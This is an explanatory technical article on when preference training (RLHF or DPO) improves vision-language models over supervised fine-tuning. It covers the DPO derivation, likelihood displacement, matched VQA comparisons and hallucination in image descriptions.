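# When preference training (RLHF or DPO) is warranted for vision-language models, and when supervised fine-tuning is enough

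## What supervised and preference training each teach a vision-language model

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images as well as text as input and answers in text. It can, for example, describe a scene or read a number off a chart. Developers teach a VLM to do this mainly by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce good answers written by people or stronger models. Many developers then add preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of answers to the same image and question, one marked better (chosen) and the other worse (rejected). The best-known methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). Preference training requires answer pairs, someone or something to judge them, and extra computation, so whether it is worthwhile depends on what it can teach that more SFT could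 not.

### The model and the order of its training

*A Survey on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2023) divides a typical model into three modules. An image encoder turns the picture into a list of vectors, roughly one for each small patch. A projector, often a two-layer network, converts those vectors into the format of the language model's word embeddings. The language model then writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the converted patch vectors in Qwen2.5-VL are part of the language model's context, like the embedding of any other token.

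Yin and colleagues count 7.7 billion parameters in the language model of the earlier Qwen-VL, 1.9 billion in the encoder and about 0.08 billion in the connecting module. So most of a VLM is a network that learned from text before it was attached to an encoder. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues, 2024) gives this separate pre-training as one reason for hallucination, meaning statements that the image does not support, because the language model tends to favour memorised text over the image.

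The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes the usual order of training. Developers first train an image encoder or take an existing one. They then align the projector with the language model, usually while keeping the encoder and the language model fixed. Next, they update all the parameters through SFT on instructions and answers, and finally they apply reinforcement learning. The ZAYA1 developers stopped after SFT and left reinforcement learning for later.

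SFT works on triples: an image $v$, a question $q$ and a good answer $y$ made of tokens $y_1,\dots,y_L$. For each token the model outputs a probability, given the image, the question and the good answer so far. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid v, q, y_{<i}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$. The sum of the logs is the log-probability of the whole answer, so the loss falls exactly when the good answer becomes more likely. Nothing else enters into it.

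### How the DPO loss follows from RLHF

Preference data needs a different starting point, because a judgement that one answer beats another does not say how good either is. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score, or reward, $r$, and that the chance of preferring one answer depends on the difference between the two scores. Write $x$ for the image and question together, $y_w$ for the chosen answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one. Then

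$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-reward response's chance to about 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to about 88%. Adding the same number to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities.

RLHF uses this model twice over. Developers first fit a reward model, a network that gives an answer a score, by minimising $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the collected pairs. They then train the VLM itself to maximise

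$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's answers. The second penalizes drift from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The KL divergence measures this drift as the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the model's own answers, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was fitted on, and because the VLM may otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

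The same paper introduced DPO, which reaches the optimum of this objective without a separate reward model. The derivation is short. For a fixed $x$, put both terms under one average and factor out $\beta$:

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

Dividing the denominator by its sum over all possible answers, $Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, makes it a proper probability distribution. The objective then equals a constant minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi_\theta$ and that distribution. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best possible model is

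$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The optimal model is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted according to reward. If $\beta=0.1$ and answer A's reward is 0.1 higher than answer B's, the odds of A over B are $e$ (about 2.7) times what they were in the reference model.

This formula is useless as it stands, since nobody can add up $Z(x)$ over every possible answer. But it can be turned around and solved for the reward:

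$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log\pi^*(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The awkward term depends only on the image and question, which both answers share. The Bradley-Terry model takes the difference of two rewards, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels. What remains of each reward is $\beta$ times the change in the answer's log-probability since the start of this stage. With the trainable model in place of $\pi^*$, write that change as $\Delta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. Maximising the likelihood of the observed preferences then gives the DPO loss:

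$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)]\big).$$

Researchers call $\beta\,\Delta(y)$ the implicit reward of an answer, and the difference between the two answers' implicit rewards is the margin. Training now needs only a fixed set of pairs and the log-probabilities that two copies of the model assign to the answers. The equivalence with RLHF holds at the optimum and assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. A real run on a finite set of pairs can end away from that optimum, as a small example shows.

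### The chosen answer can become less likely

In one example pair, with $\beta=0.1$, the chosen answer has a log-probability of −20 before training and the rejected answer has −22. The model and its reference copy are still identical, so the margin is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693. The table shows two ways training might proceed.

| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
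| Before training | −20 | −22 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Outcome A | −18 | −27 | 0.7 | 0.403 |
| Outcome B | −23 | −32 | 0.7 | 0.403 |

In outcome A the chosen answer gained 2 and the rejected one lost 5, and $0.1\times(2+5)=0.7$. The chosen answer is now about seven times as likely as before, which is the intended result. In outcome B the chosen answer lost 3 and the rejected one lost 10, and $0.1\times(-3+10)$ is also 0.7. The loss is the same, yet the chosen answer has dropped to a twentieth of its original probability. The lost probability has gone to other answers, which the pair gives no information about. The SFT loss, by contrast, falls only when the chosen answer becomes more likely.

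Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named the effect likelihood displacement and showed that, in text-only models, training on a single prompt with one-word answers is enough to produce it. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03. This was harmless because the probability moved to other spellings of yes. But when they trained OLMo-1B, a smaller model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes", which means the opposite, was among the words that gained most. On a larger scale, preference training meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests cut its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%.

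This drop in the chosen answer's probability is common. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) lists eleven earlier works that observed it, and *DPO-Shift* (2025) also found it on held-out test pairs, so overfitting to the training pairs can't be the whole explanation. Razin and colleagues attribute it to similarity between the model's internal representations of the two answers. The more similar they are, the more the chosen answer's probability tends to fall. This is a concern for image preference pairs, because the rejected answer is often the chosen one with a few words changed. If two descriptions open with the same twenty words, the log-probabilities of those words cancel when the loss subtracts one answer's log-probability from the other's, so the loss does not keep them from falling.

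Direct evidence of displacement in VLMs is weaker than has been claimed. In *ACPO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained InternVL3 models with DPO at $\beta=0.1$ and write that the likelihood of both answers collapses. Their curves show a milder change for the chosen answer, whose implicit reward rose early and then declined to about +2, while the rejected answer's fell to −25. At that $\beta$, an implicit reward of +2 means the chosen answer's log-probability ended 20 higher than before training, so this is not displacement as Razin and colleagues define it. The DPO run did lower the 14-billion-parameter model's score on POPE, a test of whether a model reports objects that are absent, from 88.48 to 86.89. Huang and colleagues attribute this drop to the decline in chosen likelihood, and their modified loss, which relaxes the pressure on the rejected answer, raised the score to 89.22.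 The modification seems to have helped on their proprietary data, but their explanation of why it helped is less certain.

A common precaution is to add the SFT loss on the chosen answer to the DPO loss. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that this largely suppressed the decline, although performance still fell on tasks outside the training target. The paper did not test the same training without the added loss. Razin and colleagues got better results by removing the pairs whose two answers were most alike.

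### What a pair adds, and what it cannot bring in

However, a preference pair can identify a specific error, which a demonstration can't do. For example, a model might describe a street scene well for three sentences and then add a dog that isn't there. If the rejected answer includes the dog and the chosen answer leaves it out, the pair shows exactly which statement training should make less likely.

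SFT also discourages errors to some extent. Next-token probabilities must sum to one, so raising the probability of the correct token lowers the others, and the most likely alternatives fall the most. But this happens only along the text of the demonstration. If the model would have opened its description in quite different words and made an error in the fourth sentence, SFT on someone else's description never trains the model on that fourth sentence.

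How well a preference pair reflects the model's own errors depends on how the pair was made. Amirloo and colleagues distinguish ranked pairs, for which several answers are sampled and then ordered by people or a model, from constructed pairs. Some constructed pairs are made by correcting mistakes, as annotators did with a model's answers for the RLHF-V dataset, and others by inserting mistakes, as GPT-4V did with good answers for POVID. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* that inserted mistakes are not the model's own, so training against them leaves the mistakes it tends to make largely in place. The objection seems right in principle, though an inserted mistake may happen to match one the model tends to make.

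A preference pair can also rank answers when no single answer is right. For example, there is no single correct level of detail to demonstrate for a description, or of bluntness for an answer about somebody's holiday photograph. Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins (2025), in *Aligning Large Vision-Language Models by Deep Reinforcement Learning and Direct Preference Optimization*, consider preference learning most useful when several answers are valid. People can also often say which of two answers is better when they could not easily write a good one, and Rafailov and colleagues give this as the reason researchers turned to preference data.

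DPO is poor at introducing an answer that the model would almost never produce. Its optimum multiplies the reference model's probabilities by a factor, so a probability close to zero stays close to zero unless that factor is enormous. Yang and colleagues argue that an answer to which the reference model gives vanishing probability can never be learned under this objective, and *P²-DPO* (2026) repeats the argument. Strictly, this holds only in the limit, because a language model gives every string some nonzero probability. The practical version of the argument concerns how DPO weights its updates. The gradient multiplies each pair's update by $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, which is 0.5 at the start and shrinks as the margin grows.

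Suppose a DPO pair prefers an expert's answer, with a log-probability of −200, to one of the model's own answers, with a log-probability near −60. If training raises the expert's answer to −170 and leaves the rejected answer unchanged, then with $\beta=0.1$ the margin is already 3 and the pair's gradient weight has fallen to 0.047. The pair now contributes little to training, even though the model would still effectively never write the expert's answer. SFT would keep raising that answer's probability for as long as the answer is unlikely.

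This is a reason SFT usually comes before preference training. Yang and colleagues first run SFT on the expert-corrected answers, to make the model more likely to produce them, and then start DPO from the resulting model. Rafailov and colleagues had already advised a similar approach for preference pairs that came from another model, which was to fine-tune on the chosen answers and use the result as the reference model.

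### A fixed set of pairs, or fresh answers

Data is on-policy when its answers are sampled from the model being trained, and off-policy when people or other models wrote them. Strictly, an answer stops being on-policy once the model is next updated. Yang and colleagues use a looser test, counting an answer as on-policy if the reference model gives it a probability above some small threshold.

RLHF produces on-policy data. At each step the current model writes answers, a reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes the high-scoring ones more likely, so the answers being scored change as the model does. Standard DPO is offline, which means it trains on a fixed set of preference pairs collected before training. Amirloo and colleagues point out that most multimodal preference datasets do not come from the model being trained, and that pairs which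 do come from it become outdated as it changes. Online DPO keeps the DPO loss but samples new pairs during training and uses a stronger model to judge them.

Off-policy pairs are particularly weak at removing errors. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) argues that the false statements a model is most likely to make remain the most likely after training on such pairs, because the pairs seldom contain them. Experiments on image description give evidence of how much this matters. RLHF trains on fresh answers instead, but it has to generate text and run a reward model throughout training. Because the reward model only approximates what people prefer, pushing too hard for a high score can also make the answers worse. Fresh answers don't solve the problem of the expert's answer at −200 either, because the model never writes that answer and so it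 never receives a score.

Researchers disagree on whether DPO counts as reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues called it "RL-free", and Nguyen and colleagues treat it as an alternative to reinforcement learning. But *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (Song, Yun and colleagues, 2025) uses DPO as its representative of reinforcement learning, so the "RL" in its title refers to offline training on a fixed set of preference pairs. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) lists preference fine-tuning separately from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer and no preference judgement is needed. When a paper attributes a gain to "RL", it helps to check which loss was minimised and who or what wrote the training answers.

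### What counts as evidence that preference training beats SFT

Many papers on preference training for VLMs compare a model before DPO with the same model after it. A rise in scores shows that DPO improved the model, but not that DPO beats SFT, because the second model has also trained on new images, questions and good answers. SFT on those good answers might have raised the scores as much or more.

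In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) tested a popular recipe for text-only models, in which SFT on answers from GPT-3.5 is followed by DPO with the stronger GPT-4 as judge. The DPO stage raised win rates, in some cases by more than 10 percentage points. But SFT alone, on answers GPT-4 had written to the same prompts, matched or beat the full recipe for every base model they tried. The gain credited to preference learning came almost entirely from GPT-3.5 being a weaker teacher than GPT-4. Sharma and colleagues warn against extending the result to human feedback, since people find comparing answers easier than writing them, whereas GPT-4 can write a good answer as readily as judge one.

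Comparing DPO with SFT on matched data is a far better test of what preference training adds than comparing a model before and after DPO. Song and colleagues set up such a comparison for VLMs after noting that earlier work typically compared a model only with its own DPO-trained version. Both methods start from the same model and use the same images, questions and chosen answers, but DPO also trains on rejected answers. Any difference in the result then comes from the rejected answers and the loss that uses them. The methods are not perfectly matched, because DPO processes two answers for every one that SFT processes and also needs the reference model's probabilities, so they use different amounts of computation on the same number of examples. The two losses may also suit different learning rates.

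A preference stage is worth adding only if it works better than two simpler alternatives. One is an instruction in the prompt, which needs no training. If a model's descriptions run too long, a developer should ask it for two sentences before collecting ten thousand pairs in which the shorter answer is preferred. The other is SFT on the chosen answers, which a developer who has collected preference pairs already has.

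Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with both prompting and SFT in their original experiments on text. In dialogue, DPO did at least as well as a model prompted with two examples. In summarising forum posts, SFT on the chosen summaries barely improved on the starting model, while DPO's summaries beat the human-written references about 61% of the time, with GPT-4 as judge. These results probably differ from Sharma and colleagues' finding because of who wrote the chosen answers. The chosen summaries came from a model much like the one being trained, so it could learn little from imitating them and more from how they differed from the rejected ones. In Sharma and colleagues' study, GPT-4's answers were far better than anything the smaller models would have written, so imitation alone captured most of the benefit.

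## A matched test on visual question answering

Song and colleagues found that DPO beat SFT on visual question answering in a matched comparison, which they posted in October 2025 and revised in April 2026. DPO had the higher average for every combination of encoder and language model in their main experiments. This is surprising because SFT would seem to be enough for the task. Most questions have one short answer, such as the value of a bar in a chart or the number of chairs in a room, and a good demonstration already contains it. But much of DPO's lead seems to come from SFT on long answers making the model worse at giving short ones, and the part that looks like better vision is smaller than the headline figures.

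### How the comparison worked

The language models were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 or 7 billion parameters. The image encoders were SigLIP2 models, from smallest to largest B/16 (86 million parameters), L/16, So/16 and g/16 (about a billion). Each model first went through projector training on 558,000 captioned images, then SFT on 3.2 million instruction examples.

After that, one copy of the model continued with SFT on the chosen answers from 20,000 preference pairs, while another copy trained with DPO on the same pairs. The test therefore compares SFT followed by more SFT with SFT followed by DPO. The pairs were a random sample from MMPR, a public dataset built for preference training on visual reasoning.

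The two copies were trained at different learning rates, $5\times10^{-6}$ for SFT and $1\times10^{-6}$ for DPO. This is reasonable, since Song and colleagues varied the rate for both methods and found that DPO needs a much smaller one. *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), which compares SFT with reinforcement learning on visual reasoning, also used a higher rate for SFT, by a factor of ten. Still, a higher rate generally means larger steps, so the SFT copy probably ended further from the starting model than the DPO copy did.

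The test used 16 benchmarks in four groups of four. The general group contains questions about everyday images. The text-and-chart group tests reading of documents, signs and charts. The vision-centric group tests skills such as judging depth, counting and spotting small visual differences. The knowledge group contains science, mathematics and exam questions that come with a picture.

### Where DPO gained

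With the 3B language model and the L/16 encoder, DPO averaged 62.6 across the 16 benchmarks, compared with 60.8 for SFT. DPO led by 4.2 points on text and charts and 2.4 on vision-centric questions, but only 0.6 on general questions and about 0.3 on knowledge questions. Song and colleagues suspect that in science and mathematics the chosen answer already supplies the facts, so a rejected answer adds little.

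Most of these gains came from a few benchmarks. On ChartQA, which tests chart reading, DPO scored 65.4 and SFT 55.1, and this difference accounts for more than half of the lead on text and charts. Nearly all the vision-centric lead came from MMVP, which uses pairs of images that encoders tend to confuse, and from CV-Bench's 3D questions about depth and distance.

DPO's lead over SFT did not shrink as the language model grew. With the So/16 encoder, it was 2.0 points at 0.5B, 1.9 at 1.5B, 1.7 at 3B and 2.7 at 7B. Much of the increase at 7B came from MMVP, where DPO scored 59.3 and SFT 46.0. Without MMVP, the 7B lead would be about 2 points, similar to the lead at smaller sizes.

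Across the seven combinations of encoder and language model, DPO won 96 of the 112 individual benchmark comparisons and SFT won 13, with three ties. Most of SFT's wins were by less than a point. The largest was on MME, a general benchmark, where SFT led by 71 points on a 2,000-point scale with the 3B model and the smallest encoder, or about 3.6 points on the 100-point scale used for the averages.

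Song and colleagues also tested the 0.5B and 1.5B models on hallucination, captioning and robustness. DPO scored higher than SFT in 29 of the 34 pairs of scores in their table, although they write that it consistently wins "across all benchmarks". None of the five exceptions was much larger than a point. One was recall on POPE, which tests whether models report absent objects. DPO raised the 1.5B model's precision on POPE from 92.9 to 94.5 but lowered its recall from 81.0 to 80.0, so the model was more often right when it reported an object but slightly more often missed one that was there. The combined score rose by only 0.1. The gain was much clearer on NaturalBench, which makes it hard to succeed by guessing from the wording of a question. On its strictest measure, the 1.5B model scored 25.1 after DPO and 16.5 after SFT.

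### Three thousand pairs against forty thousand

The most striking result concerns the amount of data. The table gives the average score over the 16 benchmarks for the 1.5B model with the So/16 encoder.

| Training examples | DPO | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 60.4 | 56.4 |
| 5,000 | 60.6 | 57.6 |
| 10,000 | 60.8 | 58.9 |
| 20,000 | 61.0 | 59.1 |
| 40,000 | 61.3 | 59.5 |

DPO on 3,000 pairs beat SFT on 40,000 chosen answers. Song and colleagues take this as evidence that DPO is more data-efficient. They also use it to answer the objection that DPO trains on two answers per example, since 3,000 pairs contain only 6,000 answers.

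The reply answers that objection, but it is doubtful that DPO's results show data efficiency. At a batch size of 256, one pass through 3,000 pairs takes about 12 updates, which is probably too few to teach a model much about charts and depth. SFT also started lower than DPO and gained more from extra data. On the 3D questions of CV-Bench, increasing the data from 3,000 to 40,000 examples raised SFT's score from 41.7 to 59.1 and DPO's from 57.2 to 61.3. One possible explanation is that DPO changed an already well-trained model very little, while SFT on unfamiliar answers first made it worse and then gradually restored its performance.

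If that is right, much of DPO's lead comes from avoiding harm that SFT causes. That would be a weaker reason to use DPO, because better SFT data might avoid the same harm. The experiments on the image encoder and on shorter answers help separate the two possibilities.

### Whether the encoder itself improves

Song and colleagues argue that DPO improves the model's vision. To check this, they detached the encoder from the language model after training, froze it, and fitted a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to its output. A classifier this simple can do well only if the encoder has already separated the categories. With the 1.5B language model and the L/16 encoder, the probe classified 50.5% of ImageNet pictures correctly after DPO and 48.5% after SFT.

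A second probe classified each patch of an image by the kind of object it belonged to, which requires information about where things are. DPO again scored higher than supervised fine-tuning, by 30.9 to 30.2 in the same configuration and by about 1.1 points with an older encoder, CLIP. The differences were small, but DPO led with all six encoders when scores were averaged over six random seeds. Under both methods, training with a larger language model produced a better encoder.

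Song and colleagues found a possible reason by mapping the size of the loss gradient on each image patch's features for a single training example. With DPO, the strong gradients clustered on the part of the image that the question was about, while with SFT they were more scattered. For requests such as "Describe the photo in detail", both methods spread their gradients over the whole image.

Their explanation is that DPO contrasts two answers, so its gradient points at the detail on which they differ. The formula makes this easier to see. Write $h$ for the image features and $m$ for the margin between the two answers. The gradient of the DPO loss with respect to the features is

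$$\nabla_h \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_h \log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_h \log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

Suppose the chosen answer is "The bar for 2019 reaches 40" and the rejected answer is "The bar for 2019 reaches 60". In DPO, the shared opening cancels in both the loss and the gradient. This leaves the gradient for "40" minus the gradient for "60", which should depend mostly on the top of the bar and the scale beside it. SFT adds up the gradients for every word of the chosen answer, including words like "The" and "bar" that many parts of the image can make more likely.

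This mechanism is plausible, but Song and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis. The maps come from selected examples, and a concentrated gradient does not guarantee a better encoder. The probes compare DPO with SFT, so they alone cannot show whether DPO sharpened the encoder or SFT blurred it.

### Moving the trained encoder into a new model

A stronger test is to move the encoder into another model. In PIVOT (Preference-Instructed Vision OpTimization), Song and colleagues attach an existing encoder to a 1.5B language model, train the combination on 3 million instruction examples and then with DPO on 20,000 pairs, and discard the language model. To test the encoder, they freeze it, connect it to a new language model and train that model in the standard way.

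Some of the benefit remained with the new language model, so DPO did more than preserve the old model's habit of answering briefly. The table shows the new model's average score with each of three encoders: the original, one trained with the PIVOT recipe but using SFT instead of DPO, and the PIVOT encoder.

| Encoder | Original | SFT throughout | PIVOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP1 So | 50.9 | 52.2 | 53.2 |
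| SigLIP2 So | 52.4 | 54.6 | 55.6 |
| SigLIP2 g | 53.9 | 55.4 | 56.7 |

Song and colleagues emphasise that the SigLIP2 So encoder with PIVOT (55.6) beats the original g encoder (53.9), which has 2.5 times as many parameters. They report that PIVOT took 18 hours on eight H100 processors, less than 1% of the compute for standard encoder training. This is useful for anyone building a VLM, but most of the improvement isn't due to preference training. The same So encoder scored 54.6 with SFT alone, already higher than the larger encoder. Replacing the last 20,000 examples of SFT with DPO added between 1.0 and 1.3 points.

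PIVOT also improved encoders trained without text, including MAE and DINOv2, by 2 to 3 points, but these tests do not separate the effect of DPO from that of the 3 million SFT examples. When Song and colleagues trained all the parameters of the new model instead of freezing the encoder, PIVOT's total advantage over the original SigLIP2 So encoder fell from 3.2 points to 0.7. A developer who plans to update the encoder should expect a gain closer to 0.7 points.

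### Three other algorithms

To see whether the result was peculiar to DPO, Song and colleagues ran three further comparisons with SFT. The method closest to DPO was mixed preference optimisation (MPO), which combines the DPO loss with an SFT loss and a third term. On the 1.5B model with the L/16 encoder, MPO averaged 61.5, against 61.0 for DPO and 59.4 for SFT, and its encoder was about as good as DPO's. MPO also trains the model to imitate the chosen answers, so imitation is unlikely to be harmful in itself. It may be harmful only when nothing else constrains the model.

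Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to a question, scores them and makes the better ones more likely, gave a larger gain. Song and colleagues trained the 3B version of Qwen2.5-VL for 1,500 steps, using a codebase for drawing boxes around objects, a task where a program can check the result. GRPO averaged 65.9 on the 16 benchmarks and SFT 62.8, with the biggest lead again on text and charts (4.3 points). The GRPO encoder also scored nearly 2 points higher on each of the two probes. But GRPO used checked answers sampled from the model, not preference pairs, so the result supports reinforcement learning over SFT for that kind of task and is only indirect evidence about preference training.

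The comparison with PPO, the algorithm behind most RLHF, is the weakest. Song and colleagues took LLaVA-RLHF, a released 7B model, and trained an SFT counterpart on its SFT data. The PPO model averaged 34.6 and the SFT model 33.1. As they acknowledge, the reward model was a 13B network, so the PPO model was trained with a different loss and also learned from a larger model's scores. It had additional preference data too.

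The LLaVA-RLHF code also keeps the image encoder frozen, so PPO cannot have changed it. The PPO model still led by 3.2 points on text and charts, the same group in which DPO with the L/16 encoder and GRPO gained most. A model can therefore improve on reading tasks without better visual features, and the encoder results can't fully explain the DPO gain.

### Shorter answers remove much of the gap

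The models had earlier been trained with SFT mostly on answers under 50 words, whereas some MMPR answers run past 100 words or place their reasoning between special markers. Song and colleagues recognised that data built for preference training might favour DPO, so they repeated the comparison on two filtered versions of MMPR. One dropped the answers with reasoning markers and kept only chosen answers under 60 words. The other kept only chosen answers under 30 words. Each version still had 20,000 pairs. The table shows DPO's lead over SFT in points, with negative values where SFT was ahead.

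| Model and data | Text and charts | Vision-centric | General | Knowledge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, original | 2.6 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 1.5B, under 60 words | 1.7 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 1.5B, under 30 words | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 3B, original | 3.3 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| 3B, under 60 words | 0.3 | 2.5 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3B, under 30 words | 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.5 | −0.8 | 0.5 |

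DPO's average lead over SFT fell by more than half in both models. At 3B, the lead nearly vanished on text and charts, and SFT moved ahead on knowledge questions. On ChartQA, the 3B model trained on the original data scored 58.5 after SFT and 67.6 after DPO. With the 60-word limit, SFT rose to 64.6 and DPO fell to 64.9. Most of the change came from SFT improving once the long answers were gone, as one would expect if those answers had been hurting it.

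Song and colleagues suggest instead that DPO learns less from short answers because the difference between chosen and rejected contains less information. That may be part of the explanation, since DPO's own scores on text and charts also fell. But it seems to conflict with their account of the gradient, in which DPO focuses on the detail that differs, because a pair of short answers that differ in one number should then be the ideal case.

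DPO's vision-centric lead at 3B, however, stayed at 2.2 points with either the original or the shortest answers. At 1.5B it shrank from 2.9 points to 1.3. These results and those from the transplanted encoders are the best evidence that DPO improves vision in a way that SFT on the same data does not. The benefit appears to be one or two points on questions about depth and fine visual differences.

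Song and colleagues also varied the share of the 3B model's training examples that were longer than 100 words or contained special markers. As that share rose from zero to 80%, the SFT model's average score fell from 62.2 to 53.2, while the DPO model's stayed steady. On vision-centric questions, the gap between the two reached 17.9 points. They interpret this as evidence that DPO copes better with a new data distribution, as earlier studies found for reinforcement learning in card games and robot control.

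This is also what one would expect from the two losses, since SFT teaches the long format along with the content, while DPO puts little pressure on the model to adopt a format that the preferred and rejected answers share. That is a drawback of DPO for a developer who wants the long format, but none of the 16 benchmarks rewards learning to write at length.

A text-only test supports the same conclusion. On MMLU, a set of exam questions without images, the 1.5B model scored 46.8 after DPO and 34.7 after SFT. Better vision cannot explain that 12-point gap. Song and colleagues suggest that MMPR overlaps with MMLU's subjects, but the SFT model trained on the same questions and chosen answers, so overlap alone doesn't explain why DPO did so much better. It seems more likely that SFT made the model lose some of its knowledge or some of its ability to answer in the expected form. The two methods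 scored about the same on two other text benchmarks, HellaSwag and GSM8K, so the loss was not general.

### How far the result extends

Filtering the data cannot make up for SFT's lack of rejected answers, and Song and colleagues suggest extending SFT to include negative examples. The imbalance hardly matters to a developer who already has pairs of preferred and rejected answers. If a developer has only good answers, the 20,000 rejected ones are an added expense, and the experiments do not show whether spending the same money on better demonstrations would have helped more.

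All the language models in the main comparison belonged to one family and had at most 7B parameters. The lead did not appear to shrink as model size increased within that range, but this is weak evidence about models many times larger, which may make fewer of the visual mistakes that the preference pairs correct. The preference data also came from a single source. With short answers, the remaining average leads are 0.5 to 0.8 points, small enough that a different sample of pairs could plausibly change them.

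Adding more pairs eventually hurt DPO. In a longer series with the 1.5B model and the L/16 encoder, DPO peaked at 61.4 with 60,000 pairs, then fell to 59.8 with 100,000 and 54.7 with 150,000. Its text-and-chart score fell from 64.0 at the peak to 50.1 with 150,000 pairs. SFT also peaked at 60,000 examples, scoring 59.6, so DPO on 150,000 pairs ended nearly 5 points below the best SFT model. Song and colleagues changed only the amount of data, and they expect that a different learning rate or weight decay would reduce the decline. A developer who applies the 20,000-pair recipe to a much larger dataset should therefore retune it and save intermediate versions of the model to test during training.

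## Describing only what is in the image

A request such as "Describe this photo in detail" calls for several sentences, so a model's answer can be mostly true and still contain a false statement. Preference training helps more on such requests than it did on visual question answering. In the clearest comparison, a 7B model initially made a false statement in 35% of its descriptions. SFT on corrected answers reduced that to 23%, and preference training after SFT reduced it to 12%. However, the final model also mentioned fewer of the things that were in the picture.

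### How supervised fine-tuning leads to false statements

*Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways SFT causes hallucination. One is bad data. LLaVA, an early open VLM, learned from conversations that GPT-4 wrote using only captions and the locations of labelled objects, without seeing the images. Some of those conversations mention things that aren't in the image, and SFT teaches the model to do the same.

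The other cause, which remains even if every training answer is true, is that whoever writes the answer doesn't know what the VLM can make out. If a reference description gives the title of a book on a shelf, but the model receives the image at too low a resolution to read it, the model can lower its loss only by giving more probability to titles that would suit such a shelf. It therefore learns to state a plausible title as fact.

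Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) saw a similar effect in *RLHF-V* when they fine-tuned their model on 1,200 detailed descriptions written by GPT-4V, a much stronger model that worked from higher-resolution images. The tuned model named 1.8 times as many objects, and 75.3% of its answers contained a false statement, compared with 55.5% without this training. The model may also have copied some errors from GPT-4V, which made false statements in 45.9% of its own answers on the same test.

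The false statements tend to be plausible guesses about the scene. Yu and colleagues took the ten objects most common in living-room photos and measured how often models wrongly reported them. For LLaVA-1.5, a later version of LLaVA, the rate was 25.2% across all images and 41.8% in living-room photos.

SFT does little to discourage such a guess, because its loss never marks a statement as false. Choosing better examples may not be enough either. Sun and colleagues used their reward model to filter out 30%, 50% or 70% of LLaVA's training data and fine-tuned on the rest, but scores on their hallucination test hardly changed. They attribute this to the lack of negative feedback, but also suspect the reward model was too weak to pick the right examples.

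### What the benchmarks count

Most hallucination benchmarks do not penalise a description for leaving things out. Object HalBench compares the objects in a description with human labels for the photo. It reports the share of responses with at least one false object and the share of mentioned objects that are false. MMHal-Bench has 96 questions, and GPT-4 rates each answer from 0 to 6, with instructions to accept answers that express uncertainty or leave out some objects. Sun and colleagues, who created MMHal-Bench, acknowledge that short or evasive answers can therefore score well.

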